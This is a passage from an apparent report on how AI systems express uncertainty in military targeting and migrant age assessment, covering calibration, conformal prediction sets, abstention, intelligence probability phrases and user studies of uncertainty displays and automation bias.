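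The model's stated probabilities were far too high, but it had some ability to rank cases. The AUROC was 0.714, so a problem that the model resolved had about a 71% chance of having received a higher probability than one it did not. That estimate is rough because the model resolved only nine problems. The program that gives everyone the base rate has the reverse combination, since its probabilities are right on average but cannot rank cases. Recalibration could lower this model's probabilities and keep the ranking.

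Results are better on easier questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that in effect guesses at random and reports its odds of being right. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. An agency therefore cannot infer calibration from a model's accuracy or release date, and should repeat its tests whenever a supplier replaces the model.

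Neither study concerned protected status. Mathematical problems and benchmark questions have answers that can be checked, whereas an intelligence report may be incomplete or deliberately false. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* also cites evidence that models' self-assessments become less informative when the questions differ from familiar ones. It notes that developers can calibrate a model from outside with temperature scaling on held-out data, but this has the same weakness. A correction that lowered the mathematical model's 62% to 10% would be badly wrong on problems of which the model could solve half. Similarly, an army might calibrate a model's answers to "is this building a school?" on records from an intact city. In a damaged city, where families may be sheltering in classrooms and lessons may have moved to private houses, that correction could make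 the model's answers worse.

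## Doubt that a single probability leaves out

Suppose a system gives two men the same 50% probability of being fighters. One is a mechanic on whom it has six weeks of data from drones and phone intercepts. He visits an enemy base twice a week, but he also repairs school buses, sleeps at home and has never carried a weapon. The other is a newcomer whose phone entered the area an hour ago. The system has no other data on him, so it uses the base rate for the area, where about half the men it screens are fighters.

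If a commander has to decide immediately, and 50% is well calibrated for both kinds of case, the expected losses are the same for both men. The difference between the cases matters when the decision can wait. Another hour of surveillance will probably leave the estimate for the mechanic near 50%, because it adds little to six weeks of evidence, but it could move the estimate for the newcomer to 5% or 95%. An analyst with one spare drone should therefore use it to watch the newcomer.

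The doubt about the newcomer is mostly epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Statisticians call the other kind aleatoric uncertainty, which remains no matter how much more evidence of the same sort arrives. The boundary between the two depends on what evidence is available, since a captured membership list would settle the mechanic's status too.

A screen that shows only "50%" looks the same for both men.

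### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train for the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. If the models disagree about a photograph, the answer depends on accidents of training, which suggests that the data contained too few similar faces. Imagine that ten models each give one girl a 50% chance of being under 18. For a second girl, five models give 10% and five give 90%. The average is 50% for both girls, but the variance has different sources:

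p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Here pᵢ is one model's probability and p̄ is the average. The total is 0.25 for each girl. For the girl the models agree on, all of it is doubt within each model. For the other girl, 0.16 of the 0.25 comes from disagreement between models, which is the epistemic part.

Ensembles fail to reveal doubt when all the models have learned the same mistake. If analysts labelled every man who drove past a base at night as a fighter, ten models trained on those labels would all misclassify a baker driving past on his way to work.

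Out-of-distribution detection looks for cases unlike the training data. The crudest method treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies this method to a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier, trained on 20 classes from a database of fighting ships, gave 28% to "training ship", which the white paper treats as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". Such low and similar scores are a good reason to ask a person. But the photograph is a hand-picked illustration, and an unfamiliar ship can also get a high score, because the classifier has to divide 100% among the classes it has. A new type of ferry with a grey hull might get 95% for "patrol boat".

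Other detectors compare the numbers the model uses to represent a new picture with those for its training pictures, and flag the new picture if it is unusually far from the nearest ones. Snow on a familiar truck may trigger the flag needlessly. A man with his hands raised may not trigger it, because the model represents him much like thousands of other standing men, even though his raised hands are what matters in law.

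A probability range gives a lower and an upper value, such as a 2% to 20% chance that someone is a child. Analysts can produce one by repeating a calculation with different samples and assumptions, as Mostad and Tamsen did for the Swedish tests. If the threshold for protection is 5%, a range of 1% to 3% or of 10% to 30% settles the decision. When the range includes the 5% threshold, as 2% to 20% does, officials should look for more evidence and protect the person meanwhile.

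A range covers only the doubts that the analyst included in the calculation. A range calculated from a million good office photographs will be very narrow, but it may still be wrong for a dark photograph taken on a beach. An analyst who tried to allow for everything that might have been overlooked would end up with a useless range of nearly 0% to 100%.

### Doubt about the data

All three methods start from the data the system holds. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, points out that what operators see is already "filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". Several kinds of doubt can disappear during this processing.

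Data may be old. Analysts might have been 98% sure ten years ago that a building was a barracks. If 5% of such buildings change use each year, the chance that this one has not changed in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance that the label is still right is about 59%. A database that stores the 98% without its date will keep returning 98%.

Data may also be missing, and software often fills the gap by inference. After a network outage, a system might have no call records for a man and assign him the average number of suspicious calls for men of his age in his district. His score then partly reflects other men's behaviour. A developer can show how much the score depends on the assumed number by running the model with several plausible values. If the man's probability of being a fighter is 35% with no suspicious calls and 80% with the average number, the analyst should see both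 probabilities and the reason they differ.

Two reports may come from the same source. An informant tells one agency that a house holds weapons, a second agency repeats the claim in its own report, and a data-fusion system receives both. If such a report is four times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, one report raises a probability of 50% to 80%. Treating the two reports as independent, as naive Bayes would, multiplies the odds by 16 and gives 94%. Calibration on other cases will not reveal that these two reports share a source, so the system has to record where each report came from.

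Finally, the list of classes may not include a person's true status. Additional Protocol I protects army medics and fighters who have surrendered, but a classifier with only the classes "civilian" and "combatant" has to divide all the probability between them. It may correctly assign a 99% probability that a medic belongs to the enemy army, but an analyst who takes this as permission to attack will be wrong. Designers can avoid the problem by treating membership, medical role and surrender as separate questions, each with its own evidence and a "not known" option.

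### Prediction sets

Instead of a number, a system can list every status that it has not ruled out at a chosen error rate. Such a list is called a prediction set. For age, it may be "minor", "adult" or "minor or adult". Conformal prediction is a way to build these sets from the output of any classifier. For an error rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. The developer collects photographs of 999 people whose ages are on record and whom the model has not seen in training.
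2. For each person, the developer subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to their true status. An adult with a 90% probability of being an adult scores 0.1, and an adult with 20% scores 0.8.
3. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 950th as the cut-off. Let it be 0.81.
4. For a new person, the system lists each status that would score 0.81 or less, which means each status with a probability of at least 19%.

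Someone with a 60% probability of being an adult gets "minor or adult", and someone with 90% gets "adult". With a more accurate model, the cut-off might be 0.3, so a status would need a probability of 70% to appear. The person with 60% would then get an empty set, a sign that they resemble neither the known minors nor the known adults.

The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new person arrives in the same way as the 999, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, and whenever it is, the set contains the true status. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces more sets that list both statuses.

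The 95% is a long-run rate across many people, not the probability that the set is right for the girl on the coast. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some applied papers wrongly call the guarantee "personalized". The guarantee can hold on average even when sets are wrong far more often for people with certain features. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data.

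### How a 95% guarantee can miss a third of the minors

If 300 of 2,000 people are minors, the 15% share that Mostad and Tamsen estimated for Sweden, a 5% error rate allows 100 wrong sets, and all 100 could belong to minors. The system would then miss a third of the minors and still meet its guarantee.

Systems tend to err by missing a protected status because rare statuses start with low probabilities. For example, software's age estimates might follow bell curves with a standard deviation of three years, centred on 17 for minors and 21 for adults. An estimate of 19 is then equally likely for a minor and an adult, so the probability of being a minor stays at the base rate of 15%. That is below the 19% cut-off used in this example, so the system lists only "adult".

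*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026), a study of chemical data, shows that the coverage shortfall for the rare class equals the surplus for the common class multiplied by the ratio of the common class's size to the rare class's. Here the sets cover 99.9% of adults, 4.9 percentage points above the 95% target. There are 5.7 times as many adults as minors, so coverage of minors falls about 28 points below the target, to 67%. In one of the study's datasets, the rare class made up 16% of cases, and sets with a 90% overall guarantee covered only 39% of that class. The underlying models were fairly well calibrated, so better calibration alone would not have solved the problem.

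The repair is to calculate a separate cut-off for each status. Known minors determine when the system may leave out "minor", and known adults determine when it may leave out "adult". The error rates can also differ, which suits cases where wrongful exclusion is worse than wrongful inclusion. The table gives the expected results for the 2,000 people:

| | 95% over everyone | 95% of minors and 95% of adults | 99% of minors and 80% of adults |
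|---|---|---|---|
| Minors listed only as "adult" | 98 | 15 | 3 |
| Adults listed only as "minor" | 2 | 85 | 340 |
| "Minor or adult" | 507 | 1,145 | 1,178 |
| Set for an estimate of 19 | "adult" | "minor or adult" | "minor or adult" |

With a 95% guarantee for each status, the system misses far fewer minors but leaves more than half of all cases open. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports a similar trade-off after testing both methods on 15 real datasets covering areas such as fraud, disease and machine failure. A 90% guarantee over all cases covered 30.5% of the rare class on average. Separate guarantees for each class raised this to 92.2%, but they also raised the share of cases without a single answer from 12.5% to 38.3%.

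High coverage can also be worthless. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, one version of the system covered 100% of the Parkinson's cases because it never ruled out Parkinson's for anyone. An age system could likewise cover every minor by always answering "minor or adult". Buyers should ask for the coverage of each status and the share of answers that leave the status open.

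Even a guarantee for each status does not give the chance that a particular answer is right. In the middle column of the table, 85 of the 198 people who get the answer "minor" (43%) are adults, while only 2% of those who get "adult" are minors. The difference comes from the base rate, as it did with the Swedish tests.

Sometimes the evidence can support only one of the two single answers, "minor" and "adult". Many girls have a mature knee before 18, but *Forensic Age Estimation of the Knee with 3D MEDIC MRI* reports that an immature knee is very unlikely in an adult. A girl's knee alone can therefore justify "minor" or "minor or adult", but hardly ever "adult".

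### When new cases differ

These guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. If poorer photographs at the border made minors look two years older on average, the system in the middle column would list 16% of minors only as "adult", up from 5%, and nothing on the screen would indicate the change. In war, there may be too few people whose true status is known to calibrate the method, in which case it offers no guarantee.

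Separate guarantees also require enough people of each status. With fewer than 19 minors of known age, the system can meet a 95% guarantee for minors only by including "minor" in every set. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 minors to avoid this. A guarantee for each sex and region would require that many in every group.

Both problems are relevant to a tool that its developers are already adding to commercial forensic software. The tool, described in *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (Venema, De Luca and colleagues, 2026), estimates age from CT scans of the collarbone, with an average error of 1.55 years. It produces an age range by adding and subtracting a fixed margin, large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors on 184 validation scans. The developers suggest treating the lower end of this range as the person's minimum age.

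The scans come from dead people in New Mexico aged 14 to 25, few of them under 18. The margin is the same at every age, but the model tends to overestimate the ages of younger people, so the lower end of the range is likely to be too high most often for the people a minimum age should protect. The developers also used the validation scans to choose the model, so its errors are probably smaller on those scans than on new ones, and the margin is probably too narrow.

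The minimum age is cautious in principle. According to *Does Lower Regression Error Mean Stronger Forensic Evidence?*, forensic guidance treats someone as having passed an age limit only when there is a "probability bordering on certainty". But Venema and colleagues also cite European protocols that take the highest minimum age when examiners assess several bones or teeth. If each minimum is too high for 5% of people and the errors are independent, the highest of three is too high for 14%. Examiners who combine minimum ages this way need a much lower error rate for each one.

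Online age checks can use the same idea with less at stake. *JAM* (2024) describes a check that accepts a user only if the lower end of the predicted age range is above the legal limit. The margin is then smaller for a clear photograph than for a blurred one, whereas a challenge age of 25 gives everyone the same seven-year margin.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomized trial with 450 people. Participants had to name objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw the fixed lists on all three tasks (59% against 55% for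 emotions). But on two of the tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people who saw its labels.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a study of 600 participants. On ordinary images, conformal sets did no better than showing the model's top label or its top ten, and sometimes did worse. They helped when the researchers had degraded the images with effects such as blur or frost, which made the model's top choices less reliable. That is mildly encouraging for poor border photographs, although these participants were choosing among 1,000 kinds of object.

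*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a third experiment, also with 600 people, on who benefits from prediction sets. In one task, participants named the occupation of a person in a photograph. The researchers compared ordinary sets with sets calibrated to give each age group the same coverage. With equal coverage, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for pictures of younger people and fell by 9% for pictures of older people, though the fall could be due to chance. Across all three tasks, equal coverage widened the gap in benefit between groups because the harder groups needed larger sets.

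Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes. This would be a bad choice for age assessment. If the software is less accurate for West African teenagers than for East European ones, giving both groups single answers equally often would wrongly list more West African minors as "adult". It would be better to accept more open answers for West African teenagers and make sure that their next assessment comes quickly.

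These experiments also provide little evidence about a choice between two statuses. A set that cuts 20 occupations to three is a useful shortlist, but "minor or adult" excludes nothing and shows only that the evidence does not settle the matter. The effect of such a set depends on who receives it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the true label if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Longer sets do not harm the expert, but the guesser is right only half the time with "minor or adult". A social worker with time to find a school record is closer to the expert, while an officer with only the girl's face to go on is closer to the guesser.

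Instead of guessing, the officer could follow the cautious rule in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) and choose the action whose worst possible result, across the outcomes in the set, is least bad. If wrongful exclusion is 19 times as harmful as wrongful inclusion, treating someone with the set "minor or adult" as an adult could cause 19 units of harm, while treating them as a minor could cause one. The rule therefore treats them as a minor, which is what the presumption of protection requires in this case.

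Hullman and colleagues object that such caution may not suit every decision, and that a set does not show how credible each member is. "Minor or adult" could describe someone with a 20% or an 80% chance of being a minor. They see calibrated probabilities as easier to turn into decisions. That is true when calibration is good, but a set is more useful when an agency trusts its probabilities only enough to rank people and has calibration cases similar to the new ones.

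### When a system should decline to answer

Abstention means that a system gives no classification. Singh and colleagues count a set with one status as an answer and send the case to a person when the set contains both statuses or neither. A system should also abstain when the case looks unlike its calibration data, when an essential input is missing or too old, or when a probability range crosses the decision threshold.

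They also derive the most that a human review can cost before abstention stops being worthwhile, which is the loss that abstention avoids divided by the number of reviews. For the 2,000 people in the table, with wrongful exclusion 19 times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the best single cut-off without abstention gives a loss of about 1,340 units. With 95% coverage for each status, the single answers include 15 wrongful exclusions and 85 wrongful inclusions, a loss of 15 × 19 + 85 = 370 units. The 1,145 reviews therefore save 970 units if reviewers are always right, so each is worth up to 0.85 units. If reviewers misjudge one person in ten, each is worth up to 0.48 units. An agency that sends the open cases to tired officers with no new evidence may gain nothing.

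When the system abstains, it should show the officer the reason, the treatment that the law requires in the meantime, and the next useful step, rather than a blank or a bare "unknown". For the girl, the screen could show that the photograph is too dark for an estimate, that she counts as a child until someone assesses her, and that the officer should take another photograph.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB sketch a military display with some of these features. A submarine's software finds three vessels, labels two as civilian and cannot classify the third. A warning shows the confidence for both labels and the consequence of each possible mistake (harm to the submarine or to civilians). The officer has to click to continue, and the system logs the click. The next screen highlights the parts of the image behind each label. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine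 to dive out of the way.

In a second scenario, software monitoring a camp detects a group of people approaching but cannot classify their activity as playing, running or digging. The officer turns a camera towards them and sees children playing. In both scenarios, the doubt leads to another look, as an abstention should.

The white paper includes no user tests of these displays, and some details could mislead users. A red box surrounds the unclassified ship, although red usually marks an enemy on military maps. The display shows the consequences of both mistakes but gives no default for an officer who remains unsure. The comparison of 28% with 20% is also doubtful, since the other 52% is spread across 18 other classes. If most of these are warships, as one would expect in a database of fighting ships, the military classes together may have scored far higher than the civilian ones.

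### From "unknown" to "hostile"

A system's abstention is evidence about a person's status only if the system abstains more often for one status than for another. An officer might still treat abstention as suspicious, thinking that the system would have recognised an innocent person. In the example with 95% for each status, the system abstains for 57% of minors and 57% of adults, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that a person without a single answer is a minor is still 15%. That is above the decision threshold of 5%, so officials should treat that person as a minor.

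In war, getting no reply to an identification signal can even be typical of civilians. Some identification devices send a radio signal that only friendly equipment can answer, so they can only return "friend" or "unknown". A farmer has no such equipment, so the result will be "unknown" every time.

NATO and American forces mark contacts on their maps with standard identities. Two of these, "friend" and "assumed friend", cover their own side. The others have roughly these meanings:

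| Identity | Usual meaning | A protected person it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the contact yet | Anyone |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it but could not identify it | A farmer without a transponder |
| Neutral | It appears to support neither side | The crew of a foreign fishing boat |
| Suspect | Its behaviour, origin or type suggests that it may be an enemy | A frightened driver speeding towards a checkpoint |
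| Hostile | Someone has identified it as an enemy | An enemy medic, or a fighter who is surrendering |

The difference between "pending" and "unknown" is useful because it separates a case nobody has examined from one that remained unclear after examination. The newcomer with the phone is "pending" and the mechanic is "unknown", although each has a 50% probability of being a fighter.

The identities that a targeting display assigns to contacts, such as "suspect" and "hostile", describe allegiance and threat, and none of them means "civilian". Moving a contact from "unknown" to "suspect" does not remove its protection, and even "hostile" does not by itself make an attack lawful. The display therefore needs a separate field for protected status, which starts at "protected" and changes only when someone records the evidence for changing it. For an enemy medic, the display would show both "hostile"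 and "protected".

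## Ways of showing doubt and what tests of them found

A field for protected status has to show how doubtful the status is. For a man with a 25% chance of being a civilian, a designer could write "likely a fighter", "75% fighter" or "one in four such men is a civilian". The designer could also fill three quarters of a bar, blur the man's icon, or hide the figure until an analyst clicks. Researchers have tested most of these formats, but some measured whether people read the figure correctly, some how much people trust the system, and some whether people make fewer mistakes. A format that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

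### Words with fixed ranges

Words are quick to read and do not suggest more precision than the evidence has, but people disagree about what they mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies in which some people took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. If an analyst reports that a building is "possibly a school", one commander may dismiss the idea while another assumes the chance is about even.

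American intelligence agencies try to prevent this with a directive, ICD 203, that ties each phrase to a range. The table applies some of its phrases to men who must be either fighters or civilians:

| Phrase | Chance that the man is a fighter | Civilians among 100 such men |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly a fighter | 95–99% | 1–5 |
| Very likely a fighter | 80–95% | 5–20 |
| Likely a fighter | 55–80% | 20–45 |
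| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 45–55 |
| Unlikely to be a fighter | 20–45% | 55–80 |

The intelligence officer Loren Voss points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) that these ranges may surprise commanders. "Likely" includes a 55% chance that a man is a combatant, and at that probability about 45 of every 100 such men would be civilians.

A range can also straddle the decision threshold, which for Christo's analyst was a 10% chance of being a civilian. "Very likely a fighter" covers men with a 5% or a 20% chance, so the analyst cannot tell from the phrase whether the formula favours an attack. The analyst would need a number or a scale with a break at 10%.

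The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood concerns the event or fact itself, while confidence concerns the analyst's judgement about it and depends on the sources and reasoning. The mechanic watched for six weeks and the newcomer known from one hour of phone data both have a "roughly even chance" of being fighters. An analyst could show the difference between the two cases, which "50%" alone does not, by stating high confidence for the mechanic and low confidence for the newcomer.

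Voss reports that analysts sometimes confuse likelihood with confidence. Readers can easily do the same, because "high confidence" beside a man's name looks like confirmation that he is a fighter, even if analysts judged only that he was as likely to be one as not. The directive therefore forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A screen could avoid the confusion by labelling one field "chance that he is a civilian" and another "quality of the evidence", though this suggestion is inferred from the problem and has not been tested.

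Operations staff have their own terms for doubt. Commanders speak of being "reasonably certain" of a target, and Voss notes that the Pentagon recognised in 2022 that operations and intelligence need common terms. Until they have them, a commander can take an analyst's "likely", meaning 60%, as "reasonably certain" without either noticing the misunderstanding.

### How readers take a language model's wording

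When a language model summarises the evidence, the phrases it uses to express doubt may not follow any agreed scale. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a review and test of models' risk communication, cites research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites evidence that models hedge little because they tend to produce answers that sound helpful and decisive.

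In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants could not see this confidence.

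People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about doubt that was missing from the explanations.

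Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But they also rated longer explanations higher, though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An analyst might likewise find a page of reasons for calling a man a fighter more convincing than two lines, even if the page contained no more evidence.

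When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers drew these cases from answers people had already given and did not run a new trial. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. An officer at a port is in a similar position if the screen shows that an age estimate is uncertain but offers no second photograph or referral.

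Hedging can help people spot mistakes if it appears in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study in which 210 people judged messages from a worker who had been told where to put a puzzle piece. With generic messages, they rated correctness at 78 out of 100 on average, with almost no difference between right and wrong placements. With hedged messages, the average fell to 56, and right placements scored 28 points higher than wrong ones. In an exploratory group, "self-hedged" messages lowered the average to a similar 62, but the gap was only 9 points, so they made people more doubtful without helping them as much to tell right placements from wrong ones.

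Developers can train a model to use a scale much like the one intelligence agencies use. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that ties hedging phrases to ranges of model confidence, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret them. Because readers still interpret the same phrase differently, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests representing each phrase by a spread of values instead of an average, which hides how much they disagree.

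Models can also interpret people's expressions of doubt differently from how people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn 11 such phrases into numbers. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do, but they gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people. If an informant's report says a house is "possibly" a weapons store, a model that converts reports into scores may record even odds when the writer meant a lower chance.

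### Percentages

People who agree on how large a percentage is can still disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she would not need to check the answer herself. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

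An officer who sees "Adult: 80% confidence" on a screen could misread it in the same ways. The officer could also take 80% to be the share of adults whom the software recognises, a mistake that was also easy to make with the Swedish board's 10% figure. "80% chance that this person is 18 or over" at least states the whole claim, but it must still be calculated using a base rate that fits the people at the port.

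Even a large difference in stated confidence may have little effect on readers. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some answers came with a label, percentage, speech bubble or sentence that indicated high or low confidence. The percentages were 85% for high and 30% for low. Across these formats, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The format made no clear difference to these ratings.

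Each person saw only one answer, so they could not learn how well the indicators worked, and they did not have to act on the answer. The small effect may therefore not carry over to officers who use the same display every day. Still, it is unsafe to assume from this result that showing a percentage is enough.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test closer to a real decision, in which people solved visual puzzles. They got 25% right on their own and between 54% and 61% when shown an AI's answer. Showing the AI's predicted probability was not clearly better than showing the answer alone. People who saw the probability corrected 38% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16% for people who saw a written explanation, but the differences among the groups could have arisen by chance.

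### Frequencies

The frequency "Of 100 people with this result, 20 are children" expresses the same chance as 20% but also specifies who is being counted. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites research that found frequencies easier to understand than percentages, especially for people who are less comfortable with numbers. It also cites successful use of rows of icons to explain risks in health care. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit for border officers, but the evidence comes from other tasks.

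A frequency also implies that somebody has counted cases. If the Home Office tested its software on 1,000 people of known age at the port, it could honestly report how many of those with a given result were children. An army that has never established who was a civilian cannot honestly say that "one in four such men is a civilian", because that would make an untested score look like a count. The phrase "such men" also needs explaining, since the share of civilians may differ between men with the same score in a village and in a besieged city.

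Displays with few dots can't show small chances accurately. With ten dots, a system that rounds to the nearest tenth shows a 4% chance that a person is a child as no dots, and chances of 6% and 14% both as one dot. If the threshold for protection is 5%, an officer can see which side of it a person is on but not how close the case is. A commander who sees ten full dots for "enemy" may think there is no chance of error when the system estimates a 4% chance. A hundred small dots would show the difference, but people in a hurry won't count them. The display could instead print "4 in 100".

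### A bar and ten dots in front of soldiers

Gardony and colleagues tested two displays on 36 active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in uniform walked towards the soldier along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from the camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some uniforms had purely friendly or purely enemy patterns, while others blended the two 65 to 35 or 51 to 49. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. A running score encouraged them to answer quickly.

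A box surrounded the figure in every trial. In one set of trials, the soldiers had only the box. In another, a bar above the figure filled up as a simulated system's estimate moved from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". In the third, a row of ten dots did the same. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

The researchers excluded seven soldiers for reasons such as discomfort, incomplete data or drowsiness, and analysed the other 29. They had expected both displays to reduce mistakes and the dots to work best. Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate, which depended mainly on distance and camouflage.

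The displays did seem to change which mistakes soldiers made. When the camouflage was pure and the figure started nearby, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy". With the box alone, 10% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 34% of their "friendly" answers, and this caution persisted with both displays. For figures that started far away, both displays removed it:

| Display, for distant figures in pure camouflage | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
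|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

A wrong "enemy" answer means that the soldier mistook a friend for an enemy. On these estimates, the share of "enemy" answers that were wrong was about twice as large with either display as before, while "friendly" answers were hardly more reliable.

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the system more when they cannot see the target well. That makes sense if the system can identify the target better than they can, but here its estimate was also worst when the figure was far away. The soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, in which time someone walking briskly covers perhaps six metres, so they probably often relied on the estimate before it had improved. If so, they showed automation bias (following a system's advice when it is wrong), and a display of uncertainty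 did not prevent it.

The evidence is thin, however. With only 29 soldiers, even the caution about distant figures without an aid was statistically borderline. The 95% interval for the gap between 18% and 38% ran from 36 percentage points in one direction to 1 point in the other, so it included zero. The interval printed for the 39% of wrong "enemy" answers with the bar is 1% to 22%, which must be a misprint because it does not contain 39%. The intervals for the box alone (6% to 34%) and the dots (20% to 47%) overlap. The published comparisons are between "enemy" and "friendly" answers under each display, so they do not directly test whether wrong "enemy" answers became more common.

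The figure was always a soldier, and the civilians in the windows belonged to a side task, so the soldiers taking part did not have to recognise civilians by their status either. Real civilians wear no camouflage, so the error rates do not apply to a target-nomination system. The experiment still gives a reason to test whether any such display makes users bolder, even when its designers added it to make them careful.

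### Blurred, mixed and moving symbols

A symbol's appearance can show doubt, so an analyst does not have to read a separate number. An icon might blur or fade as the identification becomes less certain, or blend the symbols for two possible identities. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) reports that an earlier study by Finger and Bisantz found better performance with degraded or blended icons in a radar identification task.

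If doubt is shown by blurring a man's icon, an analyst under pressure who looks only at the icon would still see it. But if the blur reflects only how often the system is right overall, the analyst won't see that it may be right far less often about people in poor light.

An analyst could also misread a blurred icon as meaning that the camera was poor, the report was old or the position was uncertain. A faint icon draws less attention, although the person it represents may most need a second look. These are inferences about how the symbols could fail in targeting. A designer could check them by asking analysts what a blurred icon means, without suggesting answers.

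A hypothetical outcome plot shows doubt through animation. Each frame shows one possible result, and each result appears in proportion to its probability. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which such plots helped people estimate a range of values better than error bars did. For a man with a 25% chance of being a civilian, a quarter of the frames would show "civilian". If the frame changed once a second, an analyst who looked for three seconds would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of never seeing the word.

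A review by DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation, found that animated displays generally worked less well for decisions than static symbols. It also describes a target identification task in which people did worse when the display added a written statement of confidence to a symbol that already showed uncertainty. The review suggests information overload as a possible reason.

### Details on request

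A map with hundreds of contacts has no room for every number and reason, so designers often hide details until a user clicks on a contact or moves the cursor over it. Rocca, Ayanwale and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control*, using a tactical map showing the output of target-recognition software. One design printed the uncertainty about each target's identity in a label. The other used a dot and revealed the details when the user hovered over it.

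The researchers paused a simulated operation at decision points and assessed how well users understood the situation. Users understood it better with the labels, which showed all the probabilities without requiring any action. But the sample was small, the study compared only two designs, and it measured how well users understood a map, not whether they chose the right target. The result also seems to conflict with the Australian review, in which extra text did harm. However, the text in that review was added to a symbol that already showed the doubt, whereas the alternative to the labels in this study was to hide the information.

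People may skip hidden details when they are in a hurry. One chatbot user whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was "in a rush", because checking it was extra work. An analyst with three minutes to confirm Christo's rating has the same reason not to open the records behind it.

Explanations may add little even when people see them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who received an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their confidence in their decisions was almost the same, at 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 respectively, and their self-rated reliance on the AI did not clearly differ. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so the level of certainty affected their confidence more than the explanations did.

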